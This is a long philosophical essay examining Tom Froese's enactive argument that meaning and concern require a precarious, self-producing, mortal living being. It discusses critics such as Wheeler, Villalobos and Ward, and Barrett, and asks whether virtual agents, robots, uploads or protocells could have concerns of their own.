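# Tom Froese on precarious life, mortality and meaning as conditions for mind

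## The problem of meaning and the claim that mind continues life

Tom Froese is a cognitive scientist who heads the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan. He trained in computer science and artificial life, the study of living processes by building simulations and robots. His OIST staff profile, *Tom Froese*, places his research in the embodied and enactive tradition. Enactive cognitive scientists hold that mind arises from a living being's self-maintaining activity in its world.

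In a 2017 chapter, "Life is precious because it is precarious", Froese argued that things matter only to a self-producing individual that can irrevocably die. He based the argument on the older enactive claim that mind continues life. He offers that claim as a way around a difficulty he finds in computationalism, the view that computation or information processing can explain life and mind.

### Why information is not yet meaning

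The problem of meaning is how things can be meaningful for a system from its own perspective, and not only for an observer. Froese points to three familiar versions. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions correctly by following rules for matching characters, without understanding the exchange. The frame problem is the difficulty of getting a program to pick out which of its many stored facts are relevant to its next action without checking them all. The symbol grounding problem is that if a system defines its symbols only by other symbols, nothing connects them to the world.

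Froese (2011), in *Breathing new life into cognitive science*, gave the plainer example of his laptop, which takes inputs, stores data and calculates outputs, yet "these events have absolutely no meaning for it". He allowed that the right algorithm might one day change this, but thought it more promising to start elsewhere.

Many researchers hope that the concept of information can explain meaning, since the word covers both a measurable quantity and something that informs somebody. Froese's main target in 2017 was the info-computationalism of Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, who adapts the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's phrase that information is a difference that makes a difference. Froese objects that the phrase has two readings. A falling stone makes a difference *in* the ground by denting it, but it does not follow that the dent makes a difference *for* the ground. Claude Shannon's mathematical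 theory of information concerns correlations between states, so it covers only the first, causal reading. In *Where There is Life There is Mind*, Michael Kirchhoff and Froese (2017) borrow an example from the philosophy of biology. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but only in the sense that one could infer the age from the rings. Calling a signal "information" therefore describes what an observer could infer from it, but leaves open whether anything is at stake for the receiver.

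Dodig-Crnkovic does specify a receiver, an "agent", but she lets an agent be as simple as a molecule. Froese replies that if every physical system is an agent, the term cannot explain how living beings differ from planets. His reply does not prove that no computational account could succeed. Froese assumes that living beings have a meaningful world and asks what about them could make it meaningful.

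### Three notions and one bacterium

The enactive answer uses three concepts that are easy to confuse. A bacterium in water where sugar is unevenly distributed shows how they differ.

The bacterium's metabolism produces the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolic reactions from dispersing into the water. If either fails, so does the other. In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for a network of processes that makes the parts and the boundary that keep the network going. For enactive writers, autopoiesis makes the cell an individual in its own right, because the cell produces the boundary between itself and its surroundings. It also introduces a minimal standard, since some events leave the cell intact and others destroy it.

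Survival by itself is a crude standard. Michael Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind*, reports the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2005 argument that it is an all-or-nothing norm. If a cell only sits and absorbs whatever drifts past, a sugary spot and a nearly empty one are equally good for its organization as long as it survives. Kirchhoff and Froese draw the odd consequence that every activity that does not kill such a system has positive value for it, while the activity that does kill it has no value for it, because the system is gone.

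Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, a system's capacity to monitor its own state and change its behaviour before it reaches the limits of its survival. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it drifts towards more sugar. On this account, less sugar is worse for the cell than more sugar well before it is in danger of starving. Wheeler notes that the monitoring may be only implicit, so the cell need not consult an inner gauge.

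The result is sense-making, in which the bacterium relates to its surroundings as good, bad or indifferent for its own way of living. A sugar molecule is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it, not because of anything in its structure, and the bacterium swims toward it as food.

On Di Paolo's account, autopoiesis needs adaptivity for the norm to come in degrees. Adaptivity also needs autopoiesis, because otherwise the norm would not belong to the system. A device could climb a sugar gradient by rule without producing itself, but its regulation would then serve a standard supplied by a designer or observer, and "better" and "worse" would be descriptions from outside.

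### Two readings of continuity

The life-mind continuity thesis generalizes from this case. It holds that mind is prefigured in life and belongs to it, so the two share basic principles of organization. On a weak reading, mind requires life, but some living things may lack minds. On a strong reading, every living thing has a mind, including bacteria. The strong reading does not imply the weak one, because some non-living things could have minds too. Ruling out lifeless minds therefore requires a separate argument.

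Labels for versions of the life-mind continuity thesis vary across the literature. In *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind*, Wiese and Friston (2021) use "weak" for the thesis that every living system has a basic mind, and "strong" for a further claim that the same concepts can explain more complex minds. In *Life-mind continuity*, Oest (2024) tries to sort out such differences by separating categorical, extensional and systematic aspects of the thesis.

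Froese's 2011 article presents the continuity of life and mind as a starting point for a science of mind. He argues that computationalism owed much of its success to a workable answer to the mind-body problem, namely that mind relates to brain as software relates to hardware. A rival theory needs its own answer, and Froese looks for one in the concept of life, which has two sides. Biology studies the living body, with its metabolic cycles and nerve signals, while phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience, studies the lived body, the one a person feels and acts with. These are the same body, and Froese suggests that a frightening visit to the doctor is enough to make this clear. The mind-body problem then becomes a narrower "body-body problem" about how two descriptions of one living thing fit together. He proposes dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of change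 over time, as a common language for both.

This works best for humans. A person has first-hand evidence that their own living body is also a lived one, but no such evidence about a bacterium. Froese and Di Paolo acknowledged the difficulty in a note to their 2009 paper on sociality and continuity. They replied that people have some access to the experience of others, including some other animals, and can correlate their own experience with its biological conditions. Extending the claim to simple organisms is therefore an inference, which weakens the less the organism resembles a human.

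Kirchhoff and Froese defend the strong reading more directly, by way of the free energy principle. According to this principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, organisms stay alive by keeping to a limited range of states, and they do this by minimizing free energy, an upper bound on how improbable their sensory input is given the model of the environment that they embody. Kirchhoff and Froese use the principle to sort the alternatives:

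- The philosopher Jakob Hohwy reads it as a theory of brains that compute with representations, inner states that can be true or false of the world. Simple organisms would then have no minds. Kirchhoff and Froese answer that the principle needs only Shannon's kind of information, and that *E. coli* can climb a sugar gradient without any inner state that is true or false.
- A very generous reading finds some mentality wherever free energy minimization occurs. Since the mathematics also fits coupled pendulum clocks, this puts minds nearly everywhere and explains little about any of them.
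- The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that basic minds need no representational content, but do need a history of natural selection that gives an organism's responses their targets. The first living things had no such history and so no minds. Kirchhoff and Froese ask about the moment when the first cell divides into identical copies and only some survive. If survival counts as selection, two physiologically identical cells could differ in whether they have minds.

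The reply to Hutto and Myin is not decisive, since they could say that selection works on kinds of response over many generations and that its starting point is vague. Kirchhoff and Froese's own criterion is self-production. A thermostat can regulate temperature correctly or incorrectly, but its makers and users set the standard. A human body also regulates its temperature, but its standard comes from the range of temperatures in which the body itself can survive. Kirchhoff and Froese conclude that basic life and basic mind arose together.

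That conclusion is in tension with Kirchhoff and Froese's concession that the ability to detect and avoid danger in advance probably did not appear at the origin of life and needed a history of selection. By Di Paolo's definition, then, the earliest cells would not yet have been sense-makers. Life and mind began together only if the crude all-or-nothing norm already counts as mental.

### The gap between cells and people

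A reader may grant that a bacterium has a basic mind and still doubt that this helps to explain algebra. Froese uses the term "cognitive gap" for the distance between the adaptive behaviour of simple organisms and the abstract thought of adult humans. He thinks it is easier to close than the gap between matter and experience because it is a gap in complexity. In their 2009 paper on the cognitive gap, Froese and Di Paolo argued that it looks unbridgeable largely because cognitive science studies individuals one at a time, a habit they call methodological individualism. If all of an organism's abilities have to be explained by the organism alone, complex behaviour seems to require complex inner machinery from the start. Froese adds in his 2011 article that children who grow up without normal social contact fail to develop advanced human capacities, while apes raised among humans pick up some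 human ways.

The paper makes one argument for each side of the gap. For simple agents, Froese and Di Paolo argued that interaction can extend what an agent is able to do, with simulations as evidence. *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction* (Froese and Di Paolo, 2008) modelled an experiment with two-month-old infants. The infants interacted happily with their mothers over a live video link, but became distressed or withdrawn when the experimenters switched to a recording of the mother. Some psychologists infer from this that infants have an innate module for detecting whether a partner is responsive. The simulation tested whether something simpler could produce a similar breakdown.

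Two identical agents faced each other and moved left or right along an endless line. Each had one sensor, which switched on when the two overlapped but did not detect the other's direction or speed. A network of three artificial neurons controlled each agent. Random noise disturbed the movements and flipped the sensor reading 5 per cent of the time. An evolutionary algorithm selected pairs by how far from the starting point they crossed each other. To do well, they had to find each other, settle on a direction and travel without losing contact. The algorithm did not reward them for telling a live partner from a recording.

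The best pair averaged a score of 268 over 150 live trials. Froese and Di Paolo then replaced one agent with a recording of its movements from the best of those trials, which had scored 321. The average fell to 19 over 150 trials with the recording, even though the recording repeated a nearly ideal performance.

The networks are small enough to show why. Contact made an agent speed up in the shared direction of travel, and loss of contact made it slow down. In a live pair, the partner responded to each touch by moving slightly away, so contact broke and the cycle began again. Neither network settled into a resting state. The recording did not move away when touched, so contacts ran together and the live agent's motor neurons approached their maximum output. The agent then slowed, fell behind and headed off in the opposite direction. The stable pattern existed only while both agents kept adjusting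 to each other.

Evolution had paired these agents only with responsive copies of themselves, so their failure with an unresponsive partner is not very surprising. But the live pairs coped with far more noise than they had evolved under, which makes general fragility a poor explanation of that failure. Froese and Di Paolo offered the model as a proof of concept and said that infant interaction does not reduce to it. Later work has made the modelling more rigorous. *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, 2023) identified 26 evolved circuits that performed well under strict testing, and again found that dynamics away from equilibrium are key to keeping an interaction going. Froese and Thomas Fuchs (2012) replicated a model of this type and described the coupled pair as an "extended body". All of these agents are programs, so the models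 provide evidence about how coupled systems behave but no evidence that anything mattered to the agents.

The second argument starts from the human side. A bacterium encounters sugar only as food, but an adult human can also see an apple as a thing that is simply there, with properties unrelated to hunger. Drawing on Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, Froese and Di Paolo argued that this detached attitude depends on other people. Someone who looks at the front of a house takes the back to exist at the same moment. They could see the back themselves only later, after walking around the building, so only somebody else could see it now. On this reasoning, to perceive a whole object is already to perceive something that others could perceive too. A creature with no grasp of other points of view would perceive things only in relation to its own projects.

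The obvious reply is that a solitary perceiver might not need other people, because she could rely on a conditional about what she would see if she were standing over there now. The philosopher Alva Noë explains the presence of hidden sides in roughly this way, by appeal to a perceiver's practical grasp of how movement changes what is in view. Husserl needs a reason why that conditional presupposes other subjects, and his argument is probably most vulnerable here. The 2009 paper also leaves to later research most of the work of extending the account from two agents on a line to a person contemplating an apple.

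### Wheeler's objection

Wheeler accepts that life and mind may share an organization but rejects the enactive account of how they do. He criticizes *Mind in Life* (2007) by the philosopher Evan Thompson, who calls the relation "deep continuity" and describes mind as an enriched version of life. Wheeler says the natural reading of this is that living things have certain non-mental properties, which eventually produce minds in some of them when enriched. Thompson's definitions rule out that reading, because he equates cognition with sense-making and defines life as autopoiesis plus cognition. Even the simplest cell then has cognition, and all enrichment happens within the mental. Wheeler finds this close to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere in nature, and complains that it hides the question of how minds began.

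Wheeler also poses a dilemma about whether cognition requires material self-production. Enactive writers call a system autonomous when its processes depend on one another and set it apart as a unit. Autopoiesis is the special case in which both the boundary and the processes are material, as in a cell. Thompson counts nervous systems and insect colonies as autonomous but not autopoietic. But if autonomy plus adaptivity is enough for cognition, Wheeler cannot see what material self-production contributes, and a non-living thing could in principle be cognitive. If Thompson instead makes autopoiesis necessary for autonomy, the nervous system no longer counts as autonomous, and life and cognition become the same thing. That would also exclude extended cognition, the hypothesis that thinking sometimes takes place partly in notebooks and other tools.

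Wheeler proposes instead that life and mind share an organization, but that cells do not have minds. In his words, "life is in mind, but mind is not in life". In the Mississippi alligator, nest temperature determines the sex of the young, so genes contribute to the result without fully specifying it. Similarly, a driver who follows road signs to San Jose is guided partly by brain states and partly by the road. Genes and brain states may both act as partial codes within a wider system, and this does not require attributing minds to genes.

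Enactive writers have a good answer to the charge of panpsychism. Self-production is a demanding condition, and Kirchhoff and Froese use it to exclude thermostats and clocks. They defend mind throughout life, a much smaller domain than nature as a whole. Enactive writers also claim less for simple organisms than the word "mind" suggests. In *Could All Life Be Sentient* (2025), Thompson distinguishes responsiveness to a stimulus from sentience, the ability to feel, and treats whether all living things are sentient as a separate question. In *Extended Life* (2010), Di Paolo agreed with Wheeler that the hypothesis of extended cognition is incompatible with enactivism, but said that Wheeler had reached this conclusion "for the wrong reasons". Wheeler had taken life to stop at the organism's membrane, whereas enactive writers describe life as a relation between organism and environment, which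 the membrane regulates.

These replies only partly answer Wheeler's complaint about definitions. Whether a bacterium's steering counts as minimal cognition or as a non-mental forerunner of cognition depends largely on whether having norms of one's own is enough for mind, and we can't settle that by observing how the bacterium responds to a sugar gradient. Wheeler's question about matter is more serious for Froese, because an organization that does not depend on its material could be written down and run on a computer. Froese answers in the 2017 chapter that the material of a living thing decays, so the organism has to keep renewing itself and can fail permanently.

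## The argument that things matter only to a being that can die

Froese (2017), in *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious*, makes two claims about death. The potential to die is part of what it is to be a living individual. And precariousness, the condition of a being that will fall apart unless it keeps renewing itself, is the original reason why anything matters to that individual. He does not number his steps, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

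1. A living individual exists only by producing itself.
2. Its parts decay, so it ends if the production stops. This can happen at any moment, and the ending is irrevocable.
3. What the individual does therefore bears on whether it continues.
4. Hence things matter to it.

Step 1 comes from the theory of autopoiesis. Froese supports step 2 mainly by tracing how earlier theorists came to take decay seriously, and step 3 follows from the first two with little further argument. Step 4 is the difficult one, and for it he relies on an assumption he makes at the start of the chapter. He assumes that a living being "is immediately presented with a meaningful world", and he treats this as the phenomenon to be explained. He adds that to live is always to be concerned with something, above all with continuing one's own manner of living.

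The argument therefore doesn't prove that bacteria care about anything. It is better read as an explanation of something Froese takes for granted. He is open about this, warning that his answer will disappoint anyone who wants a "functionalist or logical solution" and predicting that no such solution is coming. But the only rival explanations he examines in the chapter are computational. Someone who thinks, as Hutto and Myin do, that natural selection gives an organism's responses their point could accept his starting assumption and still explain it differently.

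At most, the four steps show that a precarious, self-producing life is enough for things to matter. They leave open whether something else might also be enough. To show that things matter only to a being that can die, Froese needs the stronger claim that mortality is constitutive of concern.

### Constitutive, not causal

Froese thinks mortality is a constitutive condition of concern, meaning that it is part of what concern is rather than something that brings it about. An individual that could not fail to continue would have nothing to be concerned about. Similarly, a tennis match that neither player could lose would not be a contest, even though the possibility of losing does not cause any of the strokes. Froese explicitly denies that the relation between death and life is causal.

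An organism need not be in danger for things to matter to it, because the claim concerns the constant possibility of death. The claim doesn't imply that a soldier's life has more meaning than a gardener's. It is hard to test because, on Froese's view, a cell that couldn't die would no longer be a living cell. An experimenter therefore couldn't remove only the cell's mortality and check whether its concern disappeared too, so Froese has to defend the claim by showing how well it explains both clear and difficult cases.

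### Precariousness, mortality, ageing and awareness of death

Every material thing eventually falls apart, even a rock, so precariousness has to mean something narrower. In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) define it using a procedure in which an investigator intervenes on one process and watches what happens to others. Changing a thermostat's setting makes the room warmer or cooler, but unplugging the air conditioner stops temperature regulation altogether, so the power supply is an enabling condition for it. The investigator draws an arrow from one process to another whenever the first enables the second. If every process in a set receives an arrow from inside the set and sends one to another member, the set is "operationally closed".

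A cell's membrane and its metabolism form a closed loop of this kind. So do some trivial systems, such as a grid of squares in a computer simulation where each square's resting state depends on its neighbours'. Di Paolo and Thompson add precariousness to exclude these. A process in the network is precarious if it would stop without the network's support, whatever outside support remained. Each process in a living cell tends to run down and the others hold this off, so the organism constantly has to "buy time".

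Froese's condition of mortality adds to older accounts the requirement that the individual's ending be irrevocable. He has simulated agents in mind, since a programmer can restart them. His argument does not depend on ageing, the gradual decline that makes death more likely over time. He points out that a body that stopped ageing and never fell ill would still be mortal. It would still need to eat and breathe, and it could still drown.

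Awareness of death is much rarer than any of these. A bacterium can die without having any idea of death. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought tombs were better evidence of a fully developed human mind than tools or pictures, because people who bury their dead have begun to think about what lies beyond life.

At the end of the chapter, Froese speculates that a person with no real sense of finitude would eventually run into serious existential trouble. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about human psychology, and the argument from self-production doesn't support it. Someone who wrongly believed they would live forever would still be mortal, so by Froese's reasoning things would still matter to them. He is similarly careful about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome ageing and death through technology. He disagrees with transhumanists about whether mortality is merely a burden,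 but his argument gives no reason to oppose a cure for ageing.

### From Ashby's homeostat to Varela's last writings

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four connected electrical units. When a disturbance pushed a unit's reading out of bounds, a switch kept changing that unit's settings at random until the whole machine was stable again. Ashby described such changes as the system "breaking" and becoming a different system. Froese sees this as an early hint that breakdown can have a positive role. But the machine's identity as a homeostat was never at stake, because Ashby had fixed in advance what counted as one and which changes it could undergo.

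Maturana and Varela came closer, because in their theory the components of a cell have to decay. If they lasted forever, the network would have nothing left to produce. Yet Maturana and Varela held that the properties of the components do not determine the properties of the whole. An observer describes the chemistry in one domain and the living unity in another, and the two domains do not intersect. Froese agrees with Di Paolo that this separation preserves mind-body dualism in a new form. It also means that the instability of the molecules has no bearing on the mortality of the organism. The complaint seems fair, because a starving cell dies when it can no longer replace its molecules.

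Jonas, who had studied under Martin Heidegger, connected value to mortality. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism keeps its form only by exchanging matter with its surroundings, so it always faces the possibility of ceasing to exist. Its existence has become "a task rather than a given state", and Jonas says the organism affirms itself by carrying on with that task. He asks whether one may perhaps call mortality "the narrow gate through which alone value" could enter an otherwise indifferent universe.

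Jonas puts this as a question, and much of the argument depends on the word "affirm". It is a fact of biology that organisms persist by being active. Calling that activity an affirmation is Jonas's interpretation. He reaches it by starting from human experience, in which people know from their own case that they are more than mechanisms without a point of view.

Varela took up Jonas's view late in life. In a paper published in 2002, after Varela's death, he and the biologist Andreas Weber argued that a living form occurs only in matter that does not naturally tend to take that form. Anything alive can therefore die, and eventually will. Varela had also written about his own organ transplant, concluding that "somewhere we need to give death back its rights".

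Froese connects this with Varela's earlier interest in breakdowns of everyday activity. In one example, a man reaches for his wallet and finds it gone. After a moment of confusion, his whole situation reorganizes around getting it back. The example illustrates well how an interruption changes what is relevant, but it is less useful for the argument about mortality, because losing a wallet doesn't threaten the man's life.

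### What the ancient worldviews are for

Froese also uses examples from ancient Mesoamerica and Hinduism as what he calls an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a story that makes an idea feel plausible. He wants the examples to make readers question the idea, held by many modern readers, that death is an unfortunate fact that has nothing to do with what life is.

In Mesoamerica, people killed maize plants by harvesting them, but maize also depended on people to free its seeds from the cob and sow them. Potters in early central Mexico made masks with one half of the face living and the other half a skull. In Hinduism, Vishnu preserves the world, Brahma creates it and Shiva destroys it. Froese sees a resemblance to the history of his own field, which emphasized self-maintenance in Ashby, self-production in Maturana, and death and precariousness in the later Varela.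 He suggests that the convergence may even be a case of different cultures' ideas validating each other.

That is too much to rest on two examples that he chose to suit his thesis, and they don't suit it very closely. The harvest keeps the people and the crop going, but this has no bearing on whether anything mattered to the plant. In Hindu cosmology destruction leads to another creation and the dead are reborn, whereas Froese's argument needs death to be final. He also quotes a Buddhist analysis from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the founding book of the enactive approach, in which the death of one moment of experience is a causal precondition of the next, but his own thesis is explicitly not causal. The examples may make a reader more willing to consider that death has a positive role, but they provide almost no evidence that it has the role Froese gives it.

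### A flame that can go out

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, give the example of a candle flame. The flame needs the oxygen in the air around it to burn, but not the nitrogen or argon. Nobody concludes that the flame is looking for oxygen or that oxygen appears valuable to it.

They direct the example at enactive theory in general, but it is especially awkward for the four steps above. The flame's heat melts and vaporizes wax, the vapour burns, and the burning supplies more heat. Each of these processes enables another, and they all stop if the loop is broken, so the flame seems to pass Di Paolo and Thompson's test for a precarious and operationally closed system. If somebody blows it out, that flame is arguably gone for good, since relighting the wick starts a new one. Melting the wax also affects whether the flame continues. Yet nothing matters to the flame, and the four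 steps would need to explain why.

One answer is that a flame sustains itself without producing itself. It doesn't make the wax or the wick, and it doesn't build a boundary. Villalobos and Ward expect a reply like this and say that enactive theorists would still have to explain why such a difference in organization should matter. I think most enactive writers would agree that adaptivity is a better answer.

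Froese requires an agent to regulate its exchanges with the environment by its own norms. The argument needs this requirement as a premise, because without it the argument would imply that things matter to a candle flame. A flame does not detect that its wax is running low and adjust, whereas a bacterium does something like this when it swims towards more sugar.

Some lifeless systems come closer to adaptivity than a flame does. Metal beads in a thin layer of oil, under high voltage, assemble into a branching tree. The tree repairs itself after damage, changes shape to get around obstacles, and sweeps back and forth across the oil, collecting electric charge. An observer unfamiliar with the set-up could easily mistake this for foraging. An enactive theorist can reply that the tree produces neither its beads nor its current, and that its movements may just follow a physical tendency to dissipate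 energy faster, with its survival as a by-product. This reply again relies on self-production, and Villalobos and Ward have asked why self-production makes the difference.

### Dying for a cause

People who die for a cause pose the opposite problem, because they care intensely about something and act against their own survival. If things matter to an individual only insofar as they affect its survival, a hunger striker's refusal of food looks like a malfunction.

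Froese replies that people's lives are precarious in more than the biological sense, because people try to maintain a particular way of living as well as stay alive. Metabolic needs determine what matters to the simplest organisms, but in humans symbols and open-ended desires take over this role. A hunger striker may be trying to remain someone who did not give in, or to preserve a community that would collapse if its members stopped defending it. Jonas similarly held that a feeling animal strives to keep feeling, not just to keep metabolizing.

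This explains the striker's case, but it changes the argument. In the original steps, a single thing, the living body, produces itself, can end irrevocably and has the concern. In the striker's case, the body ends so that something else, such as a political movement, can continue. A movement may not be mortal in Froese's sense, since it can die out and revive a century later when people rediscover its books.

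Enactive theorists extend the norms of the body to other things by treating self-maintenance as a principle that connects biological, cognitive and social norms, as Mojica (2021) explains in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*. A smoking habit, for instance, maintains itself through repetition while harming the smoker, so one person can contain several self-maintaining patterns that conflict. But enactive theorists still have to show that the striker's values get their importance from the precariousness of such patterns rather than from some new source. In *Enriched Enactivism*, de Haan (2020) calls the life-mind continuity thesis "the main source of worry" once existential values are considered, because emphasizing continuity risks smoothing out fundamental differences.

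Other animals also sacrifice themselves. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and it has no symbolic way of life to protect. Froese could say that the colony is the individual that continues, but then the bee's own mortality no longer explains its behavior.

### Does needing something make it matter?

The main objection to Froese is that the first three steps of the argument do not justify the fourth. Step 3 establishes only what is good or bad for an individual, while step 4 is about what matters to it. For example, high levels of radiation threaten a person's survival, but people cannot sense radiation, and it does not matter *to* a person who has no idea that it is there.

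Villalobos and Ward make this point against operational closure. An organism's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. They compare this loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. An observer sees the organism as directed towards its environment because the observer is standing in that environment. Similarly, whether an object is approaching or receding depends on the observer's position. Maturana started from the same loops as the enactive theorists and concluded that a living system, in its own operation, has no inside or outside.

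Villalobos and Ward allow that closure and selective dependence on the environment might together be enough, but they ask for an argument that they are. They do not claim to have refuted the enactive view of life. They also set adaptivity aside and do not examine precariousness, which is Froese's main premise. But precariousness alone is not enough to meet their request, because it adds that the loop will stop unless its own activity sustains it, and this is also true of the flame.

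Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, is willing to grant organisms a norm of persistence but finds it too limited. This norm counts only against states that threaten the organism's survival and does not rank the many states in which the organism survives. Barrett argues that even an adaptive system aims only at restoring itself, and that any change for the better is luck. He doubts that such a norm could "scale up" to creativity or enjoyment, and questions whether precariousness gives any basis for the positive self-valuing that Jonas called affirmation. This is a serious difficulty for a chapter meant to explain why life is precious, because avoiding destruction is a small part of what people value in their lives.

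The enactive theorists Di Paolo and Thompson concede that operational closure alone is not enough to capture how a living system generates its own norms, which is one of their reasons for adding precariousness. They also argue that an adaptive system registers its own condition as better or worse, and so has a perspective from which its dealings with the world can go well or badly.

They also cite evidence that bacteria are sensitive to their own metabolic needs. In some species, a chemical that resembles a nutrient activates the cell's sensors but does not attract the cell, because the cell cannot metabolize it. If these bacteria were only following a chemical signal, the imitation should attract them as well as the nutrient does. So the cell's own upkeep helps to steer it, which is what is missing in the case of radiation. The evidence is less useful against Barrett. Di Paolo and Thompson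 write of a norm of "continued existence and flourishing", but precariousness supports only the "continued existence" part.

The enactive reply also includes a more philosophical claim, from Jonas and the later Varela, that a living being is nothing apart from the activity that holds off its own dissolution. On this view, anyone who asks why an organism should care about persisting wrongly assumes that the organism exists first and acquires that interest later. This is a good answer to the charge that the standard comes from an observer, but it doesn't settle what "matters" means in step 4.

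If the word means only that an organism regulates itself by the conditions of its own survival, then step 4 follows once adaptivity is among the premises, and bacteria qualify. But it is then unclear why such self-regulation amounts to the meaningful perspective Froese set out to explain. If the word means a felt point of view, self-regulation does not establish it, and Froese reaches it only by assuming from the start that to live is to be concerned. Villalobos and Ward call this the "existentialist attitude", which reasons that humans know life from within and have no grounds to deny other living things what they find in their own living. That analogy is weak for bacteria. In 2017 Froese acknowledged that even some sympathetic researchers criticized the enactive idea of normativity, and he described the theory of agency as an ongoing project.

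## Whether a non-living machine could have concerns of its own

Froese holds that a being can have concerns only if its end is irrevocable, which requires the individual to be irreplaceable. Death must bring "eternal non-being rather than just a temporarily non-realized being". He requires this because a simulated creature can also run out of energy and vanish from its program. If that precariousness were enough for concern, a programmer could create concern by writing suitable rules.

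### The argument against virtual death

Froese starts from a fact about computation. The logical operation OR returns "true" if at least one of its two inputs is true. A laptop can work this out, and so can a person with pen and paper or in their head. The physical events differ, but the computation is the same. Froese extends this to whole agents:

1. A virtual agent is nothing beyond its formal organization, meaning the states and rules of a program.
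2. A computer can run that organization again exactly.
3. The new run brings back the very same agent, because there was never anything more to it than the organization.
4. So when a run ends, the agent has only paused.

Froese holds that a virtual agent's identity is purely logical, a bit like a number's. Smashing the computer is therefore irrelevant, he says, at the level where the agent exists, even if nobody kept a backup, just as burning every page a number appears on doesn't destroy the number.

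Carlos Gershenson, a complexity scientist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, sees no such gap between software and organisms. In *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009), he treats life as a kind of organization and death as its loss. He adapts a thought experiment from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which someone puts an animal in a blender. All the molecules remain, but the animal is dead because its organization is gone. When a digital organism dies, the computer erases the bits that encoded it, and its organization survives only in the observer. Gershenson thinks the same holds for robots, animals and humans. He grants that digital organization is much easier to preserve, but in a passage that Froese quotes, he insists that a particular instance is lost even if an identical one is easy to make.

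Froese agrees with him that any description of an organism's organization leaves out its matter, so recreating the organization would only produce another organism of the same kind. But he replies that a virtual agent has no matter for the description to leave out, so there is no particular instance to lose.

The dispute depends on what "the agent" refers to. A program considered as a formal structure can't die, but it can't act either. The agent moving around on the screen is a particular run of the program, on a particular chip at a particular time, and that run does end permanently. Froese's best answer is probably that the chip makes no difference to the agent, because an engineer could move the program to other hardware halfway through and the agent would carry on as before. An organism also changes its matter, but it does so by its own chemical activity, which depends on what the matter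 is like. This difference is real, but it concerns self-production and has little to do with whether anyone can make an exact copy.

Froese also argues that an individual must at least partly escape an observer's description. Organisms do, because measuring an organism means interfering with it, and an investigator who tried to determine everything about one would have to kill it. A programmer, by contrast, has full access to a virtual agent's code, so the agent is fully defined by its specification and is not an individual in its own right. Froese applies this even to simulations of autopoiesis, in which simulated molecules build and repair a simulated membrane.

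The argument confuses knowing a thing with defining it. Suppose biologists had an instrument that recorded everything in a bacterium without disturbing it. The bacterium would go on making its membrane, and it is hard to see why the biologists' knowledge would end its concerns. Froese has a stronger argument if his complaint is that the programmer decides what counts as a membrane and when it breaks, since nobody decides this for a cell. But that argument doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about the code.

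Froese calls proposals to make people immortal by uploading them as software misguided, because they remove the precariousness that makes life meaningful. His premises imply that nothing would matter to an upload, however much it talked like the original. This goes further than the more familiar worry that an upload would be a mere copy of the person, since a copy might still have a mind and a life of its own. Deleting all the backups wouldn't help, because the upload would still be a formal structure that a computer could in principle run again. This conclusion depends on the argument against virtual death.

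### Five machines

*A restartable game character* loses health until it finds food, and if it starves, the player reloads a saved game, so its death is not irrevocable. Some games delete the saved file when a character dies, but running the same program with the same inputs would still produce the same character. The character also isn't self-producing, since it does nothing to make the program that keeps it in existence.

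A thermostat can be irrevocably lost, since crushing it destroys that particular device forever. But it does not produce itself, so the target temperature cannot be called its own goal. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) criticize the computer scientist Stan Franklin for writing that any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", has one overriding concern, namely what to do next. They think a thermostat can be said to have concerns only metaphorically.

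A robot that must recharge looks for a wall socket when its battery runs low. If it doesn't find one, it stops, and when someone charges it, the same robot starts up again. Froese and Ziemke quote Jonas's remark that an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". The robot exists whether or not it is going, so it too lacks self-production. Adding an input labelled "hunger" doesn't change this, because the label means something only to the designer.

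EcoBot-II is a harder case. Its builders designed it to get its power from microbes that digest unrefined biomass in on-board fuel cells, and the microbes can die. Froese and Ziemke regard it as a symbiosis between living things and a robot that still isn't self-producing. But they add that if such a robot ever gathered all its own fuel, its foraging and the microbes would depend on each other. The self-sustaining individual might then be this loop of activity, with the robot as only one of the things that carry it out. They admitted that nobody yet knew how to identify an individual of this sort.

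The contrast with organisms is also less sharp than Jonas's remark suggests. Laboratories halt the metabolism of bacteria by keeping them very cold, then revive them years later. An enactive theorist can say that the frozen cell still has a structure it made itself and will decay once thawed unless its metabolism restarts. That seems right, but then being able to pause doesn't show that a thing has nothing at stake while it is running.

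A machine might learn by altering the fine physical structure of its circuits, so that what it has learned works only in that device and any attempt to read it out destroys it. The argument against virtual death doesn't apply to this machine, because its ending is irrevocable and nothing could replace it. It also resembles Froese's description of an organism that nobody can fully know without killing. But it still doesn't meet the requirement of self-production, because it doesn't make its own circuits, and they would stay intact if the machine were left unused.

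Suppose chemists assemble an artificial protocell, a droplet that takes in simple molecules and uses them to rebuild its membrane and catalysts. It produces itself, it will fall apart if it stops, and its end is final. If it does only this, it lacks adaptivity. If it can also detect that it is running down and move towards more food, it meets every condition Froese has set, and being made by people does not disqualify it.

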